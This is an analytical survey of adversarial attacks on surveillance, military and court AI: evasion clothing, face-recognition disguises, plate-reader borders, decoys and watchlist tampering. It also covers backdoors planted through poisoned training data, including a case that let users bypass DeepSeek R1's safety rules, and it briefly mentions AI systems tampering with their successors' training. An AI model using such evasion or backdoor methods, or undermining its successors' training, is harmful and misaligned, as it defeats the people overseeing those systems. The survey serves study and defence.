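Wu and colleagues printed similar patterns on sweatshirts and took 360 photographs of a wearer at ten places. The best sweatshirts hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time but did poorly against other detectors. Siva Kumar and Anderson judge the sweatshirts generally ineffective outside controlled settings. An intruder seldom knows which detector is in use, so the poor results against other detectors matter at least as much as the result against YOLOv2.

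Those experiments are now dated because detectors have improved a great deal since YOLOv2, but the clothes have improved too. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to fool an ordinary camera and a thermal camera at the same time. A thermal camera records heat, so it can find people in the dark, and a printed pattern alone has little effect on it. The researchers therefore made shirts and trousers from printed fabric with squares of thin aluminium film, which changes how much heat the camera picks up.

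Five volunteers took part, indoors and outdoors, 2 to 15 metres from the cameras. Depending on the detector, the clothing hid its wearers 61% to 79% of the time, compared with 9% to 20% for ordinary clothes. In simulation, the adversarial clothing had worked 99.6% of the time. The lowest figures were for YOLOv11, a much more recent model than the one in the 2019 tests. A person counted as hidden if the detector was less than 60% confident or drew the box around them inaccurately, so an alarm with a lower confidence threshold might still have sounded.

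Zhu and colleagues knew the internals of these detectors, and their results depended heavily on the detector. In simulation, clothing designed against one of the other detectors hid people from YOLOv11 only 1% of the time. A single pattern designed against four types of detector together also hid people from four further detectors 76% to 99% of the time, again in simulation.

Other new designs work from more directions. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports clothing that hid its wearer more than 90% of the time from most angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. *VFACamou* (2026) reports that clothing designed to fool Faster R-CNN remained effective as the wearer's pose and distance changed, in outdoor tests with detectors including YOLOv8.

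All these percentages count pictures rather than people. Suppose an intruder takes ten seconds to cross a yard, and a detector checks the video once a second. If his clothes hide him 71% of the time, the average in Zhu and colleagues' real-world tests, and each check is independent, he stays hidden for the whole crossing with probability

0.71¹⁰ ≈ 3%.

His true chances are better than that because successive pictures are not independent, as with road signs. They are better still if the alarm requires several detections in a row. Even so, an attack that succeeds in most pictures may not get someone across the yard undetected.

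### Disguises that defeat face recognition

For *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterns for eyeglass frames at a cost of about 22 cents a pair. The team knew exactly how the target models worked. Three of the researchers wore the frames indoors, at a fixed distance from the camera, and avoided recognition in 80% to 100% of the pictures. One of the three could not fool one model at all until he wore larger frames. He had been the only person with glasses in that model's training pictures, and the researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate glasses with him.

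The models in that test had to choose a name from a list of 10 or 143 people, so a wearer succeeded whenever the model chose someone else. A watchlist system can also report no match. *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021) tested a setup closer to this, with two cameras arranged like a live surveillance system. The software recognised participants in 47.6% of frames when they wore no makeup, and in 33.7% when they wore natural-looking makeup applied at random. When a program planned the makeup, the figure fell to 1.2%, even though the attackers did not know the model's internals.

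Commercial equipment can fail too. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial face recognition camera whose software they could not inspect. Five volunteers enrolled in the system each held a phone near their mouth, showing a pattern designed for their face. The camera failed to identify them correctly in 56% of attempts, compared with 24% to 28% for older patterns shown on the same kind of screen. The group says a blank screen or a random pattern did not have this effect, so covering part of the face does not by itself explain the failures.

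Leonenkova and colleagues designed the patterns on three published models and relied on them also working against the camera. They then used two other systems to measure how similar a person's altered picture remained to the unaltered one. The pattern that did best on the camera left a similarity of about 0.76 on Face++, a commercial service, but only 0.15 on MobileFaceNet. Systems use different thresholds for a match, so we can't tell from the 0.76 whether Face++ would still have declared one. But someone who had tested his disguise only on MobileFaceNet could badly misjudge how well it would work on other systems.

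This test used the kind of camera that controls a door, which people face directly at close range. On a shopping street, a bright screen worn over the mouth would attract attention. *Ghost Attack* (2026) uses a theatrical illusion to place a reflected image between the face and the camera. This fooled five open-source recognition models and the separate checks meant to detect fake or blended faces. The equipment has to stand in front of the camera, so this attack, too, looks better suited to an unattended identity check than to a crowd.

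*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a patch that does not have to be tailored to the wearer. The researchers designed it on one model, and it fooled a different one. They tested it on ten people indoors and leave open whether it would work on commercial systems. None of these experiments took place in a busy street with a police camera, where people turn their heads and pass at different distances. Poor conditions make recognition harder for the police and a carefully designed pattern less reliable.

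### Making the software name someone else

Sharif and colleagues also used their glasses for impersonation. They assigned each wearer two randomly chosen targets. The table shows how often the model identified the wearer as the target, first counting every prediction and then only those above a confidence threshold.

| Wearer | Target | All answers | Confident answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man, 41 | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
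| White man, 41 | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| South Asian woman, 24 | Middle Eastern man, 24 | 88% | 75% |
| South Asian woman, 24 | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
| Middle Eastern man, 24 | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| Middle Eastern man, 24 | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The threshold stopped two of the six attempts completely and had no effect on two others, so success depended heavily on which two faces were paired. An attacker who can choose among many targets will do better than one who must match a particular person. Sharif and colleagues thought a success rate of one in six might be enough to open a door that allows unlimited attempts, but perhaps not to fool a surveillance camera.

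Someone might deliberately match a face on a live watchlist to act as a decoy, even though the police would then stop them. Sharif and colleagues suggest that an attacker could confuse the police by making cameras in distant places report her presence at the same time.

Recorded footage is more dangerous for innocent people. A robber could wear glasses that make him resemble somebody in a police database, and when investigators search for the face in the footage, the software may suggest that person. A disguise that imitates nobody in particular can also implicate someone, because some systems return a list of the closest faces, however weak the resemblance. If the disguise has pushed the robber's own photograph off the list, everyone on it is innocent.

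### Misread number plates

A plate reader has to find the plate in a picture and then read the characters. In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) attacked both steps with a printed border that sits behind the plate and covers none of it, which they argue makes the border legal in Texas. The border reduced correct readings by 49% overall and by 60% in full sun.

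A second border was meant to make the software read a particular false number, which differed from the real one by two characters. It succeeded 14% of the time. That rate is poor for a driver trying to avoid detection, but the false number may belong to someone else, whose car would then be recorded in places it had never been.

The attack failed at night with a camera flash. The plate reflected the light strongly and the paper border did not, so the number stood out. The first border even increased correct readings by 35%, probably because it helped the software find the plate. Many plate readers in use rely on infrared light, which also makes the plate stand out, but Kalidasu and Ganapathy did not test infrared cameras. They suggest that a reflective border might solve the problem.

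They also had full access to the software, a free program called fast-alpr. They designed the border for one car and one plate, and do not claim that it would work on anything else. The attack is new in how little skill it required. Commercial AI assistants wrote all the code and suggested the two techniques that mattered most, and the attack cost less than $100. This weakens the sceptics' argument that such attacks take too much effort, at least where the attacker can obtain the target's software.

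### Too many alarms to check

An attacker can also defeat a surveillance system by making it raise too many false alarms. In his Belfer Center report, Comiter describes a hypothetical attack in which someone causes a video alarm to classify stray cats and moving trees as intruders. The guards lose patience and switch it off, which lets the real intruder walk in.

The method depends on how many alarms the staff can check. If A alarms arrive in an hour and staff can check only c of them, a real alarm has roughly a c/A chance of prompt attention. With 90 alarms and 30 checks, that is about one in three. Staff may also check each alarm less carefully, since nearly all of them are false.

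Face recognition can produce a flood without any attack, because it makes so many comparisons. The expected number of false matches is

passers-by × names on the watchlist × false matches per comparison.

If 20,000 people pass a camera, the watchlist has 5,000 names, and one comparison in ten million produces a false match, the police will get ten false alerts. If they then lower the threshold from 0.60 to 0.50 because disguised people are getting past, they would catch the man in the earlier example, who scored 0.55. But if the change makes false matches ten times as common, the same crowd will produce 100 false alerts. A few people in patterned glasses could therefore cause many more false alerts about other people.

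An attacker doesn't need an adversarial pattern to flood a system with false alarms either. A picture of a person may set off a person detector, and a photograph of a wanted man may set off a face recogniser that doesn't check for a live face. But operators can see a flood as it happens and send someone to look or post a guard at the fence, whereas a successful evasion gives them no warning.

### Tampering with the watchlist or the model

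A watchlist is a set of photographs with names attached. Someone who can edit it doesn't need to understand the model to attack the system. If they replace a wanted woman's photograph with an innocent person's, the system will miss her and flag the innocent person. This is ordinary data tampering, and the usual protections apply, such as limiting who can edit the list and recording each change.

A blended photograph is harder to notice. Suppose two unrelated people have a similarity of 0, which means that their lists point in perpendicular directions. A list exactly halfway between them has a similarity of

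cos 45° ≈ 0.71

with each. Against a threshold of 0.60, that single entry would match both people. Real blends won't fall so neatly in the middle, but the arithmetic shows why systems need a separate check for them. It is one of the checks that *Ghost Attack* defeated.

A face recognition model may contain a backdoor. Siva Kumar and Anderson describe an attacker who corrupts public pictures used for training, so that the system admits anyone with a panda sticker on their forehead. They say people have demonstrated this scenario, or ones very like it, against deployed commercial models. In a watchlist system, a similar trigger could make the model miss whoever wears it or match them to a name the attacker chose.

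Backdoors have been demonstrated, but none of the surveillance cases described earlier involved a backdoored recogniser or a poisoned watchlist. That is only weak reassurance, because backdoors are hard to detect and outsiders rarely get to examine police systems. Watchlist tampering should be easier to discover, since anyone who compares the photographs with the original case files can find a wrong one.

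### Compared with a hat, a mask or a stolen plate

Most people who want to avoid a camera have simpler options than attacking the model. A mask with dark glasses can hide most of a face from any model, and the wearer doesn't need to know which one the police use. A wide-brimmed hat may be enough against a camera mounted high on a wall. *Adversarial Camouflage* notes that physical attacks on face recognition often require special manufacture, equipment or a design made for one person's face.

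Crude methods can work on the software too. At a 2021 workshop that Siva Kumar and Anderson describe, participants fooled a face recognition system with exaggerated makeup. Sharif and colleagues found that randomly coloured glasses made Face++ misidentify some pictures. The clearest comparison comes from the makeup experiment with two cameras, where random makeup reduced recognition by 14 percentage points and planning the makeup reduced it by another 32. The experiment did not compare planned makeup with a mask.

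A planned disguise has the advantage that people may not notice it, which is why the intruders in Gilmer and colleagues' example needed one. *Invisible Mask* (2018), which describes an attack with infrared light, makes the same point about a wanted man in a veil. Sharif and colleagues add that a person in ordinary-looking glasses can blame the software if it fails to recognise her. The advantage is greater where the police can order people to remove masks, and much smaller for the clothing in these experiments, because a guard watching the screen will see the loudly patterned suit.

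A stolen plate works on every make of reader, by day and by night, because the reader reads it correctly. Kalidasu and Ganapathy's border, by contrast, produced the intended number 14% of the time on the one program it was designed for. But if the owner reports the plate stolen, its number can trigger an alert. A driver who expects that might prefer the border, which leaves his own plate in place, so a patrolling officer who checks the records will find nothing suspicious.

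### What a human reviewer can catch

Reviewing alerts protects people from false matches but does nothing about missed ones. In a made-up example, 100 wanted people pass a camera, and the software correctly reports 80, misses 20 and also reports ten innocent people. If an officer compares the photographs and rejects nine of the ten false matches, only one innocent person gets stopped. But the officer never sees the 20 people the software missed. If the officer also wrongly rejects five correct matches, 25 wanted people walk past instead of 20. Tired or trusting reviewers may reject far fewer false matches than in this example.

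Human review works best against the most impressive-sounding impersonations, in which the attacker looks very different from the target. Software may match a 41-year-old man in odd glasses to Milla Jovovich, but an officer who compares the two pictures is very unlikely to accept the match. An attacker who expects a reviewer would choose a target who looks like him, which leaves him fewer targets. A reviewer can also correct most misread plates by looking at the picture, since the border covers none of the characters.

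Tampering with the watchlist is different, because the officer is comparing the passer-by with the wrong photograph. If someone has put an innocent woman's picture under a wanted person's name, her face will match the photograph and a careful officer will confirm it. Similarly, the software and the officer will both read a stolen plate correctly. To catch either error, the officer has to check something other than the match, such as the woman's identity documents or the make and colour of the car.

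Finding people the software missed takes a different kind of check, because a miss produces no alert for anyone to review. The police could put volunteers' photographs on a test watchlist, send the volunteers past the cameras, some of them in disguise, and count how many the system reports. They could also have a reviewer watch a random sample of the video in which a person detector found nobody. The reviewer would easily see patterned clothing that hides its wearer from the detector.

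## Can an enemy deceive military AI?

An army hiding a missile launcher from a drone has much the same problem as an intruder hiding from a camera, except that the army can prepare for years and the drone may be kilometres away. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) examines how useful attacks on AI would be to such an army. The RAND team, which included Lohn, who wrote the CSET primer, concluded that attacks meant to hide things pose less risk to the US military than academic papers imply. They argue this well for large assets watched from far away, but they did not study decoys, and small drones in Ukraine now fly much closer to their targets than the aircraft in RAND's scenario.

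### RAND's search for a hidden asset

In the scenario, the US side uses three kinds of sensor to look for a valuable enemy asset. Cameras take ordinary pictures. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from radio echoes as the aircraft moves, so it works at night and through vegetation. Signals intelligence intercepts radio traffic, in this case speech. An AI model searches each stream, because people could check only a small part of the data. Another program combines the findings, and staff review what the software reports. They never see what it misses, so the enemy only has to make the software miss the asset.

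The team assumed that the enemy could not break into the computers, since an enemy with that access could do worse things than alter pictures. Any attack therefore had to change something physical, such as the paint on an object or the sound of a transmission.

Unlike the others, the first experiment used digital changes, to measure how much an attacker gains from stolen information. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to sort tiny pictures, 32 by 32 pixels, into ten classes such as trucks and ships, and it got 73% of them right. They attacked it with the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues. For cases where the attacker lacked the model itself, they built a substitute and relied on the attack transferring from it to the original.

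| What the attacker had | Model's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 8% |
| Its design and training data | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Random guessing would score 10%. An attacker with complete knowledge did only ten percentage points better than one with none, so secrecy would not have protected this model. The team still advises the US military to protect its models and training data, because every missing piece of information makes an attack slower and more expensive.

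Attackers who know nothing about their target will rarely do this well in practice. The researchers suspect that their substitute closely resembled the target because the pictures were so uniform. Real products differ more, and the attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on unfamiliar cars, for example, mostly failed. RAND's figures therefore probably understate how much stolen information would help a real enemy.

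The team also tried two defences, and both had drawbacks. An army could train several models on separate parts of its data and switch to a spare if an enemy stole the one in use. But with the data split three ways, each model scored 10% to 12% against an attacker with no knowledge, compared with 18% for one model trained on all the data. Shuffling the pixels in a secret order made the attacks much weaker but cut the model's ordinary accuracy by 20%.

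### Patches on a Jeep

For the second experiment, the researchers drove a Jeep through desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (120 metres). They attached printed patches to the Jeep, laid others along its route and allowed themselves full knowledge of the three detectors they were trying to fool. When they added the patches to images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. The printed patches worked only when the drone flew low. At 100 feet, for example, they made detectors report two objects instead of one Jeep. Above that height, the pattern was too small for the camera to resolve.

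The researchers give no success rates for the printed patches, and one detector often labelled the Jeep a building even without them. The effect of distance is still believable, because it follows from geometry. An object of width L at distance D covers about

F × L / D pixels,

where F is the camera's focal length in pixels. With F = 1,000, a patch two metres wide covers 67 pixels from 30 metres (100 feet). From 7,600 metres (25,000 feet), the height RAND gives for a realistic surveillance flight, it covers about a quarter of one pixel. To cover 67 pixels from there, it would have to be roughly 500 metres wide. A camera with five times the magnification would still require a patch of 100 metres, about the length of a football field. Zhang and colleagues arrive at a similar size, and point out that nobody could put such a patch on a vehicle.

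Video gives the detector many chances to find a moving vehicle. At 30 frames a second, a pattern that worked in 99% of frames would still allow one detection every

1 / (30 × 0.01) ≈ 3.3 seconds,

which is often enough for software to follow the vehicle. As with road signs, successive frames are not really independent, so the vehicle might stay hidden for longer.

### Radar and intercepted speech

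A printed pattern does not fool radar, so the team considered corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that send a radar pulse straight back. A reflector one foot wide can return as strong an echo as an object of 500 square metres. The team simulated reflectors in radar pictures of ten types of military vehicle. Reflectors at the centre of the vehicles lowered the detector's score for finding and identifying the vehicles from 57 to 32 out of 100. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining the detector on pictures with reflectors raised its score back to 56. A reflector also produces a bright spot on the radar picture, which may prompt the other side to send a camera.

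An enemy with the right equipment could transmit false echoes instead. These can deceive both the software and a person reading the radar picture, so the enemy has no reason to design them for the software alone. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI does not add a weakness to radar that an enemy would exploit in the field.

They were less confident about speech. They tested a model that identifies speakers on recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers. It named the right person 82% of the time on average, and the team tried four ways of lowering that figure:

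| Change to the recording | Speaker correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Adversarial noise, computed for the purpose | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Fewer sound samples per second | 32% |

A 10% cut in the number of samples was enough to lower accuracy significantly, and listeners could not hear the difference. RAND cites these results as evidence that crude methods beat sophisticated ones, but the comparison is unfair because the adversarial noise was designed to make software transcribe the wrong words, and the team tested it on identifying speakers. The noise worked every time in its intended use. People heard one recording as "we plan on retreating", but the software transcribed it as "continue forward".

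The attack failed over radio, because the radio added so much noise that the software could not transcribe even unaltered speech. A newer attack, FAKEBOB, needs no knowledge of the model's internals and worked in 70% to 100% of tests in which a loudspeaker played the sound. Most of those tests took place in quiet rooms. Zhang and colleagues accept that attacks on speech software may soon become a practical concern.

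### Combining the sensors

Finally, RAND argues that an enemy would have to fool several sensors at once. To assess this, the team examined the Uber crash in Tempe rather than running an experiment. The car had lidar, radar and a camera. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed its label for the pedestrian at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of her movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Two of the three sensors had failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote among them would also have failed. The researchers recommend software that tracks each object over time, whatever its current label.

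The rule for combining sensors also determines which kind of deception works best. Suppose an enemy can fool each of three sensors half the time, independently. If one detection is enough to raise an alarm, the enemy hides a launcher from all three only 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time, but gets a decoy reported 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the time. If all three sensors have to agree, hiding works 87.5% of the time and decoys work 12.5% of the time. Under a majority vote, both work 50% of the time. An army that tunes its system to find hidden launchers will therefore report more decoys.

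### Why decoys are different

Zhang and colleagues base their conclusion on the difficulty of such attacks and the alternatives to them. The enemy needs information that is hard to get and a way past several sensors, and the patches may be too large to use. Simpler methods are often cheaper. The team also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that researchers had shown only their best examples.

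The team left out decoys because of limited time and resources and the sponsor's preference. The obstacles to hiding apply less to decoys. A decoy needs to look like the thing the model has learned to find, but it doesn't depend on a fine pattern that disappears with distance, and its builders don't need to know how the model works. A metal dummy may also look right to radar. In his Belfer Center report, Comiter recalls the inflatable tanks that the Allies parked across the Channel from Calais in 1944, which German analysts took for an invasion army. He argues that AI shares those analysts' weakness because both work by matching patterns.

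Decoys can also overwhelm staff with false reports, as false alarms can overwhelm security guards. But Zhang and colleagues note that defenders can use a picture of each decoy they discover to retrain the model.

### Captured drones and staged pictures

Comiter is more worried than RAND about what an enemy can learn. Battlefield communications carry only limited data, so the US military wants its models to run on the drones. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone may also get the model, and would then have the same full knowledge of it that RAND gave its most successful attacker.

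An expert committee that advised the US Air Force took the opposite view in the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023). It judged that attacks requiring full access to a model are unlikely to be practical against systems with normal military protections, and expected enemies to break in through ordinary software flaws instead. That judgment is reasonable for a model on a guarded server, but less so for one on a cheap drone that flies into enemy territory every day.

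Comiter and the committee both warn that an enemy can corrupt training data by staging what the sensors record, as in the earlier example of launchers disguised as farm trucks. The enemy could also hide its new launchers and drive only the old ones in daylight, so the model never learns what the new ones look like. According to the committee, frequent retraining on battlefield footage keeps a model up to date but gives the enemy more influence over what it learns.

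The people who label the pictures are another possible weak point. Labelling takes so long that armies may give the work to large numbers of non-experts or outside companies. Comiter fears that this will make it hard to control who can see or change the data. Because military branches share data, one dishonest labeller could damage many models.

### Backdoors in models that armies buy

An enemy could also tamper with a model before the army receives it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, study this danger in the most advanced general-purpose models. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Performance tests will usually reveal sabotage. Subversion can be a constant political slant, which testers can find by asking enough questions, or a backdoor, which waits for a trigger and may stay inactive throughout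 testing. The most serious form would be a "secret loyalty", where a model works for the attacker without needing a trigger and adapts to avoid discovery. Banerjee and Aarne think current models can't do this.

An enemy could corrupt a military AI model in three main ways. An outsider can plant text on public websites and hope that a developer uses it for training. An insider can corrupt the smaller, mostly private datasets that developers use to refine a model, and can first check whether the planted material will get past the filters. An intruder can replace the finished model with a corrupted copy.

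The first route may require surprisingly little text. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that 250 planted documents could create a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, according to Banerjee and Aarne. The larger models did not need more documents, though the result may not hold for models far beyond that range. Checking by hand would be hopeless. Suppose a training set has 100 million documents, 250 of them planted, and an inspector reads s of them at random. The chance of coming across at least one planted document is

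1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)^s.

That chance is still only 22% after 100,000 documents, and the inspector would also have to recognise the document. Testers also cannot try every possible trigger, as the National Academies committee acknowledged. It recommended monitoring deployed systems for drops in performance.

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, because they have the strongest motives and the most money. They rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely to try, though they think terrorists are less likely to succeed. They also include AI systems with aims of their own, which might tamper with the training of their successors. They consider criminals less likely to attack, because criminals have easier ways to make money.

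A backdoor would remove the main obstacle in the Jeep trial, because the attacker could choose a trigger that stays visible from a distance and in poor light. The evidence that anyone has put a backdoor in an army's AI is much weaker than the evidence that it is possible. In Banerjee and Aarne's real-world example, a security researcher planted text in public code that later became training data for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and the text helped users get past the model's safety rules. Their military example, a drone that will not attack targets with a certain marking, is hypothetical.

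### Striped trucks and dummy launchers

Russian forces in Ukraine began painting trucks with bold black and white stripes in 2026, apparently to confuse the software in Ukrainian drones. In *Zebra Trucks*, experts told RFE/RL that a detector learns to associate military trucks with features such as green paint and the letter Z, so a striped truck may not resemble anything in its training pictures. They had not measured the effect. If the experts are right about the purpose, this is an evasion attack in a real war, and the military now has a known case. It also fits Apruzzese and colleagues' argument that real attackers use simple methods, since painting stripes requires no access to the model and no calculation.

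The paint has disadvantages. According to Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026), it makes a truck easier for a human pilot to see and does nothing against thermal cameras. People still fly most combat drones, as Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a translation from The Economist, reports. But the stripes could pay off even so. Suppose they lower the chance that software finds a truck from 80% to 40%, and raise the chance that a human pilot finds it from 50% to 60%. If software does the searching on a share s of drones, the stripes help when

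0.4 × s > 0.1 × (1 − s),

which means whenever s is above 20%. The percentages are guesses, but they explain why an army might accept being more visible to people.

It may be hard to tell, even after the war, whether the stripes worked. Britain painted ships in similar patterns in the First World War. Fast Company reports that enemies attacked the painted ships on 1.47% of voyages and other ships on 1.12%, but that a smaller share of the painted ships sank when hit by torpedoes.

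The drones also weaken RAND's argument about distance. The US-made Hornet, which reportedly costs $6,000, has to fly into its target. A truck's paint is clearly visible from 30 metres, about the distance at which RAND's printed patches worked. An operator can reportedly choose an object that AI has flagged and let the drone finish the attack. Stripes might therefore prevent the software from flagging the truck, or make the drone lose it on the final approach. A Ukrainian official told RFE/RL that a person always authorises the strike. This helps prevent attacks on the wrong vehicle, but the AI could still miss the intended target.

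Most deception in the war in Ukraine still targets people. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recalls making a fake radio call from a command post in Pokrovsk because he knew Russian forces were listening. Russian troops have placed visible dummy launchers near well-hidden real ones, according to Defense Express' *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*. They have also put mannequins in trenches, as Miller (2026) reports in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*.

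These methods differ in whether a person looking at the same data would also be fooled, and that determines what helps against them.

| Method | Would it fool a person? | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Net over a launcher | Yes | A different kind of sensor |
| Dummy launcher or fake radio call | Often | A different sensor or source |
| Jamming | No, but the data are lost | Another channel or sensor |
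| Stripes or printed patch | No | Human review, retraining, thermal cameras |
| Backdoor trigger | No | Monitoring, a replacement model |

A dummy that fools people can also work well against AI. If an army has ten launchers and 30 dummies, and a drone's software cannot tell them apart, only one strike in four hits a launcher. The other side then needs an average of four Hornets, which cost $24,000 in total, to hit each launcher, instead of one. Retraining the software will not help unless the dummies differ from the launchers in some way that the camera can record.

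### Language models in the command post

During the African Lion exercise in Morocco in May 2026, US Army staff used Project Maven's targeting software. Users query its data through Anthropic's language model Claude, according to military and industry sources cited in CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026). A person approved the target, and an officer said one decision took three minutes and might have taken two or three hours five years earlier.

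Some of the text such a system handles may come from the enemy, for instance in intercepted messages or captured documents. This makes a prompt injection like the one in the Brazilian court filing possible, at least in principle. The enemy could also lie. Even a perfect machine transcript and summary of Maurin's fake radio call would have misled whoever read it.

In three minutes, an officer can look at the picture behind a recommendation but probably can't send another aircraft to check it. Human approval is therefore a weaker safeguard when most of the time saved is time staff once spent checking. The National Academies committee found that researchers did not yet understand well how attacks affect people and AI working together.

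### What official tests have found

DARPA has run two programmes on the problem. DARPA's *GARD* describes the first, which developed defences against deception. According to DARPA (2021), the programme produced Armory, a public testbed for trying defences against known attacks, and improved a free library of attack and defence tools. A DARPA official told DefenseScoop (2024) that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had given some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. Even the best available defences might not work in battle.

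The second programme, SABER, is meant to find out how well military systems withstand attacks in the field. DARPA wrote in *SABER* that nobody had demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the risks to battlefield systems remained "largely unknown". In a series of exercises, teams will attack autonomous ground vehicles and then drones. They will receive different amounts of information about their targets, as in RAND's first experiment, and will have to consider several sensors at once, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

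The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors or the data links. The work is recent. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported BAE Systems' contract in February 2026. Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract in May, so some of the findings may not arrive until 2028, and the military may keep the most useful ones secret.

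Accounts of other official exercises give little idea of how well the systems resist deception. In late 2023, Australian scientists simulated electronic, optical and navigation attacks on British and American robotic vehicles. *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* (Cooper, 2024) quotes a US official on the trial's purpose but gives no results. In October 2026, DARPA sent four robotic vehicles to hunt simulated enemies at Fort Knox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. The vehicles moved and detected targets by themselves, and a person approved each shot. The exercise was about combining such vehicles with weapons and other equipment, so its success does not show that they can resist deception.

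### The most exposed uses

Small attack drones appear to be the most vulnerable to deception. They carry few sensors and fly close enough for paint on a target to affect what they recognize, and enemies regularly capture them. Some also complete the attack without further human input. Wasting a drone on a dummy is a small loss, but a drone that mistakes a civilian truck for a military one can kill people.

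Software that sorts large amounts of intelligence may miss something for months before staff notice, because they see only what it selects. A backdoor in this software would be especially damaging, because many units may use the same model. Surveillance of large fixed sites is harder to deceive. Most adversarial patterns fail at that distance, and analysts can compare several sensors and usually have time to review the result. Even these systems may report a well-made dummy as real.

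### How fast an army can respond

Zhang and colleagues compare attacks on AI with the contest over radio and radar in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's equipment. The side that noticed a failure, withdrew the equipment and replaced it faster gained an advantage. The researchers expect an army to need days or weeks to develop a fix for an AI system, hours to install it and weeks to train staff in any new procedures. Noticing the attack could take much longer, since it depends on luck, spot checks or statistical warnings.

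The value of speed can be estimated. Let D be the number of days an army takes to notice that a camouflage pattern is fooling its model, R the days it takes to replace the model, and N the days the enemy then needs to introduce a new pattern. The enemy is protected for a share of the time equal to

(D + R) / (D + R + N).

If D is 60, R is 10 and N is 30, the enemy is protected 70% of the time. Replacing the model in one day instead of 10 would lower this only to 67%, while noticing the attack in five days instead of 60 would lower it to 33%. In this example, an army should fund faster detection before faster retraining. It could send a second kind of drone over a random sample of places where the software found nothing, and compare the results. Zhang and colleagues recommend support staff who watch for patterns in the software's failures.

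Comiter also recommends that the US develop such attacks for its own use, as a modern equivalent of radar jamming. He argues that the military would learn from this work how to protect its own systems, but warns that a working attack could leak and be used against the US.

Updating a model quickly helps most when the enemy's deception is slow to change. As Zhang and colleagues observe, nobody is likely to keep repainting a pattern the size of a football field if the other side can detect each version within days. Trucks are much easier to repaint, and photographs of Russian trucks already show swirls as well as stripes. Suppose an army takes five days to notice a pattern and one more to replace its model, and the enemy then takes two days to paint a new pattern. The enemy is protected for six days out of every eight, or 75% of the time, unless training on earlier patterns also helps the model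 recognize the next one. A thermal camera may be a better investment against paint than faster retraining.

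## Can a party to a case manipulate AI used by courts?

Parties to a case supply much of the material that court software processes, which gives them an opportunity to manipulate the software. People have tried this with language models, and one Brazilian court has found hidden instructions in at least 40 filings. None of the cases described here shows that an instruction changed a decision. A party can influence a risk score more by lying than by attacking the model. The people who run forensic tools have more control over the results than the parties do.

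### One answer on a form

Many risk scores used for bail, sentencing or parole simply add up points:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is 1 if the answer to a question is yes and 0 if it is no, and each w is the number of points for a yes. In this invented example, the tool recommends detention at six points or more.

| Question | Points for yes | True answer | Answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
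| Is the defendant under 23? | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Has he missed a hearing in the past two years? | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Does he have another charge pending? | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Is he out of work? | 1 | Yes | No |
| **Total** | | **6** | **5** |

The defendant changes the recommendation from detention to release by falsely claiming to have a job. This fits the definition of an adversarial example, but it takes no machine learning, since he only has to guess which answer looks better. The lie works only because his true score is exactly at the threshold, and an official could expose it by phoning the supposed employer. The defendant can't edit the court records that show the pending charge and the missed hearing.

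A dishonest or careless clerk can do more harm. A clerk who wrongly records that a defendant missed a hearing could raise the defendant's score from four points to six. The judge can still order release, but may have little reason to doubt the score.

An insider or supplier who alters the formula can affect everyone it scores. If being out of work counted for two points, every jobless defendant who used to score five would reach the threshold. A lawyer can notice the change by adding up the points by hand if the formula is public, but needs another way to check it if the formula is secret or the model is too complex to work through by hand.

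### A biased model that looks fair

Two popular programs, LIME and SHAP, estimate which facts about a person mattered most to a model's prediction. They make many altered copies of the person's record, run the model on them and measure how its output changes. Then they fit a weighted sum to the results and report the facts with the largest weights as the most important.

A dishonest supplier can exploit the fact that the altered copies often look unlike any real person's record. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a model e that works as follows:

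e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) if it doesn't.

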